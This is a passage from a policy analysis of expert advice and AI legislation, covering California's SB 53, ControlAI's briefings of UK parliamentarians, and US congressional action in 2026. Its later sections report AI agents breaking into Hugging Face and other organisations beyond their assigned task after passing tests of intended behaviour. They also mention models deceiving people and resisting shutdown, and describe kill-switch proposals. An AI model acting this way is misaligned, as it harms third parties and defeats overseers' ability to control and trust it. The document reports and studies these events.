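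So the legislature kept most of the disclosure rules while weakening the factual claims that justified them. It looks as though legislators agreed on rules they could accept for different reasons, then removed the claims that some of them could not accept. If the evidence had persuaded them to support the bill, they would probably have kept it and argued about the rules. But Wiener may have given up the wording simply because findings have little legal effect.

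### Both sides quoted the report

The argument over which companies the law should cover is a good example of symbolic use. Bommasani and colleagues advised against relying on computing power alone. They also cautioned against general measures of company size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and possibly dangerous model.

In July, committee staff quoted the advice about computing power to justify adding another test, annual revenue of more than $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested. Revenue is a measure of company size, and in September the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the experts' caution about company size to argue against the bill. By then Wiener had raised the threshold to $500 million, which exempted more companies.

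Each side cited a real sentence from the same report. The trade groups said they wanted the law to cover any sufficiently dangerous model, which would have broadened it, but they also asked for lower penalties, more time to correct mistakes and fewer disclosures. The experts' view of DeepSeek probably had little to do with the groups' position.

The episode also casts doubt on the reasons Newsom gave for his veto. He had complained that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models and didn't consider whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53 doesn't consider that either, and its strictest parts apply only to the same kind of models, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The difference was that SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies. They no longer had to be able to shut a model down or hold back a dangerous one, and the maximum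 penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can face it.

### Did the report make the law, or make it respectable?

On one reading, Newsom lacked a scientific basis for regulation, California's experts provided one at his request, and he signed a bill that followed many of their recommendations. This would be the strongest evidence for the deficit model in AI policy.

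The rival reading is that a compromise was already available and the report made it respectable. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments that companies had already made. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors were already doing. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill without an expert group convened by the governor, although the bill's sponsors could have read the California draft in March. On this reading, Newsom needed a way to sign a frontier AI bill a year after vetoing one, and the report by eminent scientists let him do so without admitting that he had changed his mind.

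The provisions on which the experts and the companies disagreed should help to show which of the two readings is right. The experts favoured independent assessment, industry opponents resisted it, and the audits were removed from the bill, which supports the rival reading. But the final law does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally. The experts had stressed the need to oversee internal use, while the trade groups had objected to the reporting schedule and the security risk. The July version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential. The trade groups also sought a 60-day period in which companies could correct violations without penalty, and did not get it.

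The Senate approved the early version of the bill by 37 votes to none. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), it approved the final version by 29 to 8. The change suggests that the bill lost support because of the added duties that the experts had recommended, even after Wiener weakened them.

The rival reading therefore seems right about the law's overall shape but wrong about some of its contents. Companies' willingness to accept disclosure probably set the limits, and within those limits the report influenced which duties Wiener added and how he described them. The report also helped protect the bill politically, because opponents could hardly dismiss the conclusions of a group the governor had chosen. Newsom influenced the bill through negotiations as well. When he signed it on 29 September, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) quoted Wiener thanking him for "working with us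 to refine the legislation". The press release does not show whether Newsom's staff asked for changes because of the report or because of the companies, though records of the negotiations would.

### Why California's report has a law

The California report is much easier to connect with a law than the international report, although the international report had more authors, more governments behind it and probably more readers. The most obvious difference is that Newsom, who asked for the California report, had the power to sign or veto a bill and had said in public what he wanted to know. Once his own experts had answered, vetoing another bill for lack of evidence would have been awkward. The governments that met at Bletchley Park had asked for a shared understanding of the science, which does not commit any of them to a particular decision.

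California's experts also published their final report at a useful time. In June, SB 53 had passed one chamber and was waiting in the other, so Wiener could amend it within weeks. This was close to the well-timed, well-defined decision that Weiss thought was rare. The international report is scheduled around summits, so its timing may suit some countries' legislatures better than it suits others.

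Jurisdiction also made a difference. California's legislature and governor could pass a law covering many of the leading AI companies because those companies are based in the state. Nominees from 30 countries reviewed the international report, but no single legislature could enact it for all of them. Each government would have to turn the findings into its own rules, as California did, and those rules may draw as much on local experts as on Bengio's team.

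Finally, there was political demand in California before the experts started writing. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, Wiener was determined to try again, and a coalition of campaign groups and unions supported him. Like the instructor who told Brazilian mayors about tax letters, the experts offered a method to people who already wanted the result.

These differences all favoured California, so a comparison of only two reports cannot show which mattered most. The New York bill suggests that political demand can be enough without a governor's report, but Newsom's veto suggests that it is not enough when the person who has to sign the bill is unconvinced, or wants to appear so. An expert group is most likely to be worth a government's money in that second situation, when a majority is already in favour and one powerful person is asking for a reason to agree.

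## ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians

ControlAI's briefings were unsolicited, unlike the California report, which Newsom requested. In late 2024, with no contacts in politics, the campaign group began emailing members of the UK Parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By May 2026, 125 of these legislators had signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

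ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), blames their inaction on an "awareness gap". He writes that decision-makers are largely unaware that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that countries will not accept the burden of preventing it until they understand the danger. ControlAI aims to meet everyone with a role in the democratic process, explain the risk and ask them to act. This approach almost purely applies the deficit model, although Miotti claims only that awareness is a necessary first step.

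### From a cold email to a signature

The fullest outside account of the campaign is lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), which compares it with other British campaigns. The account describes ControlAI's method as a funnel that runs from a cold email to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in parliament. García Martínez, who leads this work, first tried to identify parliamentarians interested in AI, but that was slow and reached few people. Cold emails worked better than she had expected. She kept writing to parliamentarians who did not reply, and some thanked her for it.

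Two ControlAI staff usually gave the 45-minute briefing. They began with the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, then explained that AI models learn from data and that even their developers do not fully understand how the models work. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown.

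She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public can use them. The comparison is easy to grasp but imperfect. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, and a drug company knows which trials a regulator expects, but there is no accepted test that would show a superintelligent system to be safe. A rule requiring proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban for now. ControlAI wants a ban, but the statement it asked parliamentarians to sign does not mention one.

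The statement opens with the 2023 warning about extinction, which it attributes to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

Several staffers and MPs who saw the statement early told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". People did sign, perhaps partly because the sentence about extinction only reports what others have said, which is true whatever the signer thinks of the risk. The last sentence asks the government to keep a promise, which is one of the safer requests a backbencher from the governing party can make. lgonza describes the signatories as recognising an extinction risk, which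 goes further than the statement does.

### What the first 70 knew, and what persuaded them

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures. She judged 80–85% of them to be only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

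Few offices had the staff or time to do much better. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four staff, even fewer than MPs, and most of the aides the briefer met said they wanted to learn about AI but had no time. This supports the deficit model's ignorance premise, though the evidence is one person's impressions rather than a test. People who accept a meeting about AI may also know more than their colleagues, because the subject already interests them, or less, because they feel they need to learn about it.

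About one in three of those she briefed signed the statement. Some had never heard of the risk, so the acceptance premise seems to hold for them too. But she attributes much of what worked to authority. Some parliamentarians remarked that even Bill Gates had signed the 2023 statement. She also brought recent newspaper articles, which they often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had commissioned. In the poll, 79% of the British public supported a UK AI regulator, and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

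A politician learns only about her voters from a poll. She might therefore have signed after such a meeting because she understood why AI systems are hard to control, because she trusted Hinton, or because she noticed that the position was popular. ControlAI could find out which of these reasons mattered by leaving the names or the poll out of randomly chosen briefings.

She met several kinds of objection. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, a misunderstanding that information can correct. Others distrusted the source of the warnings, suspecting that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, so she pointed to other people who warn of it.

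One parliamentarian objected that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous, because that is what boards are for. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly, and expects most people to concede that they don't. This reply is effective in debate but doesn't settle the question, since regulators don't work perfectly either. Others pointed out that governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet, and asked how they could manage something as powerful as AI. They doubted governments' ability to control AI more than they doubted the danger, so a more vivid account of the danger might only have discouraged them further.

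One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask for something practical to do, saying that a person could "go home very aware" and not know how to help. The parliamentarian accepted the message but could not act on it, much like the congressional staff who asked Orpheus for draft legislation. García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

### How support spread

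The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to secure, according to García Martínez. The number then grew steadily with each briefing, and growth became easier once it reached 40 or 50. Supporters introduced ControlAI to colleagues, and MPs were more willing to get involved when they saw people they trusted doing so.

The published totals fit this account up to the end of 2025. Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, reported that the campaign passed 100 supporters that December. The May 2025 figure in the table below is estimated as one-third of the people García Martínez had briefed, so it leaves out anyone who signed without meeting her.

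| Date | Supporters | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | |
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 | 4 |
| Early December 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

The rate of new signatures nearly tripled and then fell by half. When García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster, signatures were already coming in more slowly. ControlAI may have run out of parliamentarians who were easy to persuade, or it may have moved its effort from collecting signatures to debates and amendments.

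The share of politicians who signed after a briefing also rose. lgonza puts it at 48.5% by May 2026, counting only those who did not already support the campaign, and reports more than 160 meetings. If there were exactly 160 meetings, each with a different politician who had not yet signed, then about 78 of them signed. If 24 of those signatures came from the first 70 meetings, the other 54 came from the next 90, a rate of 60%.

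ControlAI's pitch may have improved with practice. But in later meetings its staff could also show parliamentarians a longer list of colleagues who had signed, and supporters probably introduced them to people who were inclined to agree. Both the list and the introductions fit the network account. The content of the briefing alone can't easily explain the rise from one-third to 60%, because García Martínez says she kept about 80% of it the same while she tested new material.

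### Signatures without a briefing

The same figures imply that many supporters did not need a briefing to persuade them:

$$125 - (0.485 \times 160) \approx 125 - 78 = 47.$$

About 47 of the 125 signatories (38%) must have signed by email or before their meeting began, since lgonza excludes both groups from the conversion rate. García Martínez's own count gives a similar result. By February 2026 she had briefed 126 parliamentarians in person, which would produce about 61 signatures at a 48.5% conversion rate, but the campaign had more than 100. ControlAI would have needed about 258 meetings with people who had not yet signed to get all 125 signatures from briefings at that rate.

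The estimate of 47 is rough. ControlAI held somewhat more than 160 meetings, which would lower the estimate, but some of those meetings were with staff or existing supporters, which would raise it.

Emails from constituents explain only a few of the remaining signatures. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone produced five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That leaves around 40 people who signed for other reasons, such as a colleague's example, a news story or ControlAI's own email. These signatures suggest that many supporters needed little explanation or already agreed, but they do not refute the deficit model, because an email also contains information.

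The conversion rate also leaves out parliamentarians who never replied. lgonza calculates that the 125 supporters were 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. Miotti says ControlAI wrote to all of them, so roughly one in nine accepted a meeting. The 48.5% covers only those who accepted, who were probably more open to the subject than the rest.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

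ControlAI has also secured meetings with legislators outside the UK. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza. A series of parliamentary hearings followed, and Miotti, Bourgon and Tegmark testified at them. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices over a similar period. ControlAI also had one member of staff in Germany, and by March 2026 the number of lawmakers met in Canada and Germany combined had passed 100.

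ControlAI's own *Superintelligent AI* gives the latest totals, with more than 400 lawmakers briefed across the four countries, over 125 supporters in the UK and over 30 in Canada. If most of the Canadian supporters signed after a briefing, lawmakers there signed at about the same rate as the first 70 in Britain, when the campaign was new there too. In Canada, though, ControlAI had the advantage of being able to tell people that dozens of British politicians had already signed.

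### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's comparison set ControlAI beside eight British campaigns that the evaluators had chosen for variety. They recorded how many people each campaign recruited, how long this took, how many staff worked on it and what advantages it started with. Two of the eight did not recruit parliamentarians at all. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months.

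For the other six, the last column gives a rough figure, calculated by dividing the yearly total by lgonza's staff range for each campaign.

| Campaign | What parliamentarians did | Recruited | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
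| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | About 50 in 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

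lgonza concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns, which is fair. The more specific claim that direct briefings recruited more people per staff member than Zero Hour's pressure from constituents is doubtful. If Zero Hour had one person working on parliament, its rate was 45 a year, well above ControlAI's. If it had two, its rate was 22. ControlAI's own rate also includes people who signed without a briefing. With only the 78 or so whom briefings converted, it falls to about 20 per staff member.

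The yearly rate also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and systematic ones to November. If the count starts in September, ControlAI gained 75 supporters a year, fewer than the People's Pledge did.

lgonza also argues that ControlAI started without the advantages that other campaigns had, such as founders with political connections, famous supporters or existing public support. The absence of connections seems right. But ControlAI could show every parliamentarian a warning signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies, which is worth at least as much as an early signature from Boris Johnson, one of the People's Pledge's advantages. lgonza also counts a YouGov poll showing 61% support for a referendum as an advantage for that campaign, while ControlAI's own YouGov poll found 87%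 support for safety requirements. Voters may have cared much more about Europe than about AI, but a briefer can use either figure.

The campaigns rank differently when judged by lawmaking. More than 100 organisations and 200,000 letter-writers supported the Big Ask, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. The People's Pledge contributed to the referendum. Both campaigns built public pressure as well as a list of parliamentarians, so the comparison gives little reason to think that a quickly assembled list is enough to change the law.

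### The evaluators' interests and the missing control group

lgonza and the other evaluator belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators declared this conflict of interest at the start, published their components for criticism and listed several limitations. They still concluded that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, which a comparison of recruitment rates cannot establish.

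The eight campaigns show how quickly politicians signed other statements in other years. None of them serves as a control group, because they don't show what the same politicians would have done about AI without ControlAI. lgonza responds that ControlAI must have been the main cause, because parliamentarians had spoken out in such strong terms only in the UK. This is reasonable evidence that ControlAI caused the signatures, since politicians can't sign a statement until someone writes it. It is weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's views, and selection effects weaken it further.

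ControlAI could test its briefings more fairly without turning anyone away. Suppose 160 parliamentarians agree to a meeting over a year, and a coin toss decides whether each is briefed at once or after three months. Researchers would count how many in each group raised loss of control in parliament during those three months. If 5% of those waiting and 15% of those briefed did so, the 10-point gap would be only slightly larger than the nine points that chance could plausibly produce. Researchers could easily miss a smaller effect, but donors would still learn more from an uncertain result than from another list of signatures.

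Zelizer's trial in a US state legislature is still the closest thing to such a test. His briefings raised cosponsorship by five percentage points, compared with the same legislators' support for bills he had not explained. ControlAI's 48.5% can't be compared directly with that figure, because nobody has subtracted the support that parliamentarians would have given without a briefing.

### From signatures to a shutdown clause

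After signing, ControlAI's supporters also raised the issue in Parliament and the press. In December 2025, MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles. In January 2026, the House of Lords discussed the danger in two debates, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. Peers repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings, about one for every six signatories.

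The most concrete proposal was NC12, an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency that threatened lives, national security or critical infrastructure. Sobel called these "last-resort powers" in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Ministers would also have had to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

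Eleven MPs from three parties backed the "kill switch" proposal. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and could have challenged a shutdown order in the High Court. The government did not endorse the plan.

NC12 is a clear case of instrumental use by one legislator, because ControlAI's advice went directly into a legal text. It is less clear that the other backers had accepted the case for extinction risk. Miotti promoted the amendment as a defence against both superintelligence and hackers who misuse British data centres, so an MP who worried only about hackers could support it. This broader appeal helped the amendment politically, but it also made support for the amendment weaker evidence of what MPs believed about extinction risk.

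The House of Commons finished its work on the bill on 16 June. MPs voted on three amendments, including one on reliance on foreign technology, which they rejected by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill seems to have gone to the Lords without Sobel's powers, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who also supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed similar powers there. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

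A serious practical objection to a kill switch is that a British minister could use it only on data centres in Britain, and the most dangerous system may be running in another country. Mondaq's article argues that a kill switch needs international agreement to be effective. Without such an agreement, a British switch could still stop an attack launched from British computers, one of the uses Miotti had in mind.

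### The superintelligence bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can get around or disable the authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that developers could use to build such a system.

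This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but it makes the ban hard to apply in advance. A company may not know whether a system can defeat the authorities until it has built the system, so enforcement would depend mostly on the rules on precursors.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills like this rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq expected it to go little further.

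The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement, because it asks for a ban by name and sets its signatories against the government. ControlAI had 93 supporters in Westminster in May, so many of them may have been willing to go further, though some of the letter's signatories may have been new. Parliamentarians also had other reasons to sign by then. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic had found that its own models had compromised three organisations, and Coxon had resigned. The briefings may have prepared parliamentarians to see these events as a loss of control rather than ordinary hacking. That would be conceptual use, but it cannot be distinguished from the effect of the news by timing alone.

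### Who meets ministers

Part of Sobel's problem was a lack of votes. About 46 of ControlAI's supporters in May 2026 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Even if all of them had voted for NC12, they would have supplied far fewer votes than the 77 cast for the amendment on foreign technology, which failed. For amendments to government bills, ministers' agreement usually matters more than the number of supportive MPs.

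lgonza used official records to count meetings about AI between ministers and outside organisations from October 2024 to December 2025. Industry and other supporters of AI had at least 530, of which 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the lead department on AI. That is about five a week. ControlAI had roughly one meeting, and none at that department.

lgonza reports that industry voices outnumbered others at the department by 8.7 to 1 across 350 meetings, which implies about 36 meetings with people from outside industry. Elsewhere the same comparison gives only 28 non-industry voices, against 37 meetings for Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone. With 28, the ratio would be about 11 to 1. Perhaps one figure counts meetings and the other counts something else, but the imbalance is large either way.

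These numbers measure access, and lgonza accepts that they do not prove undue influence. Ministers are supposed to meet businesses, and a meeting about AI may concern a data centre or a government contract rather than safety. No one can compare ControlAI's 160 meetings with parliamentarians to an equivalent figure for industry, because MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet. Several MPs told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them too.

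A backbencher can spend 45 minutes on an unfamiliar subject and sign a statement the same day, with little downside for anyone. A minister can put a clause into a government bill and expect it to pass, but she has to answer for its effects on investment, other departments and relations with the United States. A minister who sees companies every week will hear about the drawbacks in detail. ControlAI's briefings supply detail about the danger, which may be why they have worked better on people who do not have to weigh it against those drawbacks.

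On 19 October 2026 the government proposed its own amendment to the cyber security bill, meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would let officials inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever the companies are based. ControlAI had spent two years calling advanced AI a threat to national security, and pressure from its supporters may have helped persuade ministers to act.

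The July break-in is the more obvious cause. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links it to amendments from another peer, Lord Tarassenko, that would give the AI Security Institute powers in law. It also notes that 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an open letter warning that attacks run by AI would become more widespread within months. Ministers could therefore hear much the same warning about cyberattacks from the industry and its critics, but they had no such agreement when ControlAI asked them to ban superintelligence.

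## Briefings, incidents and stalled legislation in the US Congress in 2026

Experts had been briefing Congress on frontier AI for three years when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Members responded with bills within two days, and by mid-September dozens of them were promoting proposals to regulate AI models. In early December none of those proposals was law. Incidents, resignations, voters and briefings all pushed Congress in the same direction that year, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each. The order of events helps rule out some causes, because a warning cannot have caused a bill that senators were already negotiating when it was given.

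### What members heard in April

On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives, academics and think tank staff. Members raised their own concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. One Republican asked about fake pornography, another feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force, and a Democrat raised AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Senators had similarly raised their own concerns at the 2023 hearing with Bengio and Amodei.

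The members were already aware that AI might be catastrophic. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". By contrast, one expert, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible limits in place. Because his doubts were about his colleagues, more information about AI would not have helped him much.

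Also in April, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards removed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes two alarmed Republicans. August Pfluger of Texas called what he had seen "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails, and Andy Ogles of Tennessee said Congress was "light years behind". A demonstration has an advantage over a list of signatories because legislators can see what the model does without taking an expert's word for it. But Pfluger and Ogles spoke to reporters soon afterwards, when any effect should be near its strongest. The demonstration also showed misuse, which is little evidence of whether AI systems would escape their developers' control.

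By spring, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately given the committee's staff classified briefings to warn them about models the companies had built that were unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had kept its Mythos Preview model from the public for that reason. OpenAI said it had also briefed several other committees and the White House.

On 29 April Sanders held a public panel at the Capitol with researchers from North America and China. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, complained that governments had done little in response to three years of warnings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat from AI. That was a little unfair to Schumer, who had held a closed forum on it in 2023 that hardly any senators attended.

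### Bills that were waiting for a reason

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on Tuesday 21 July. By Thursday, House members had proposed two bipartisan bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Six other members, led by Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the Frontier Act, which would require independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

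Bills like these almost always take longer than two days to write. The Frontier Act would create a senior government post and a licensing system for auditors, and override state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte had introduced a federal framework for AI in April, so he and his colleagues probably had much of the text ready, and the break-in gave them a reason to introduce it that week, as Kingdon's multiple streams theory would predict.

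Obernolte's position had changed a lot since 2024, when he downplayed the danger and opposed licences for frontier AI. His 2026 bill was consistent with that opposition, since it would license only the auditors, but he now wanted an official to be able to halt a company's work to prevent a catastrophe. New information may have changed his mind. He may also have wanted a national law to replace state laws that companies disliked, and accepted some power over dangerous models to win Democratic support.

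Before the disclosure, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards, he spoke to OpenAI employees and said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed such tests. This is symbolic use, since he already held that position, but it is reasonable because the break-in was evidence for it.

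The Senate's main AI bill stalled despite the incident. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Cruz postponed his committee's work on AI bills until September because the parties could not agree, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that the three had once been close to proposing the bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

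### Coxon's resignation and the week that followed

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, quit Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The next day, the California Democrat Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency, and the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress. The same day, Hawley told OpenAI's Sam Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the break-in, and Sanders invited senators to his private briefing. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

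Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, offered an explanation in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report: "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." This is wrong as a description of Congress, because Bengio and Russell had testified in 2023, and Curi notes that Congress had held many briefings and hearings since.

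It may be roughly right as a description of most members. Five senators attended Bengio and Russell's hearing, about six attended the forum on doomsday scenarios, and ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress. Even with no overlap, that is about 29 of 535 members, or about 5%. Other sessions reached far more members, including the first forum, where more than 65 senators heard mostly from well-known technology executives. After three years of briefings, the typical member may therefore never have discussed loss of control with someone who studies it.

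But Coxon did not brief anyone either. He wrote a post that spread widely online, and members could hardly avoid hearing about it from reporters. Other insiders had quit and warned the public before him. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and Congress did not respond. The most obvious difference is that Coxon wrote seven weeks after AI agents broke into another company. He also became more believable four days later, when the head of the company he had just left called for a slowdown.

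Some reports overstated Coxon's influence on the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill. He may have made the senators move faster, but they had already started work. Citing Semafor, LaCasse (2026) writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that his resignation was the main motive for the bill. The Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), describes lawmakers as "jolted awake" by the warning, but describes the bill as already in the works. Companies and campaign groups were by then commenting on a draft, and Thune and Klobuchar had got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress.

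### Sanders's briefing and Schumer's request

Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra spoke at Sanders's private briefing on 16 September. There seems to be no public list of the senators who attended. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican there. A few hours later, Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's off-switch bill.

On the morning of the briefing, before it began, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy would ask for a vote on the bill that day, so the briefing probably did not persuade him to act. The only Republican whom Sanders attracted was a senator who already had a bill on the subject, which is a clear example of a selection effect.

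Paul's objection sounded like an appeal to the deficit model. According to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), he said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Paul's question about doctors raised a fair concern about the bill's scope, which an amendment could have resolved. His committee proposal might have been a sincere attempt to learn or a polite way to block the bill. He missed Hinton's briefing that day, which makes the second explanation a little more likely.

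Senators did have gaps in their knowledge, and the Senate itself had created some of them. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff could use three chatbots but no AI agents, because the official in charge of the chamber's cybersecurity had not approved any. The restriction is sensible given what agents had done in July, but it means that an aide drafting rules for agents may never have seen one work.

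On 14 September Schumer, now the minority leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, limiting China's access to American technology and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Nobody seems to have reported whether the briefing took place. Classified briefings do get reported, as happened in April, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the administration did not give this one.

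Other Democrats had already been asking similar questions. In June Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to submit advanced models for government testing before release. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its policy on limiting access to such models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By then the White House had written a testing framework but had not disclosed its contents. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were asking again. The senators lacked information that no outside expert could have supplied.

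### The Hawley hearing

In testimony to Hawley's hearing on 30 September, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face. He said the agents knew they were acting outside their assigned task, and that they had earlier got reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they would do what their developers intended. He gave a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

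He also made two specific requests of the senators, whereas advocates in 2023 had often arrived without one. He asked for much more openness, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also asked for the government to make companies spend less of their computing power on automating AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half.

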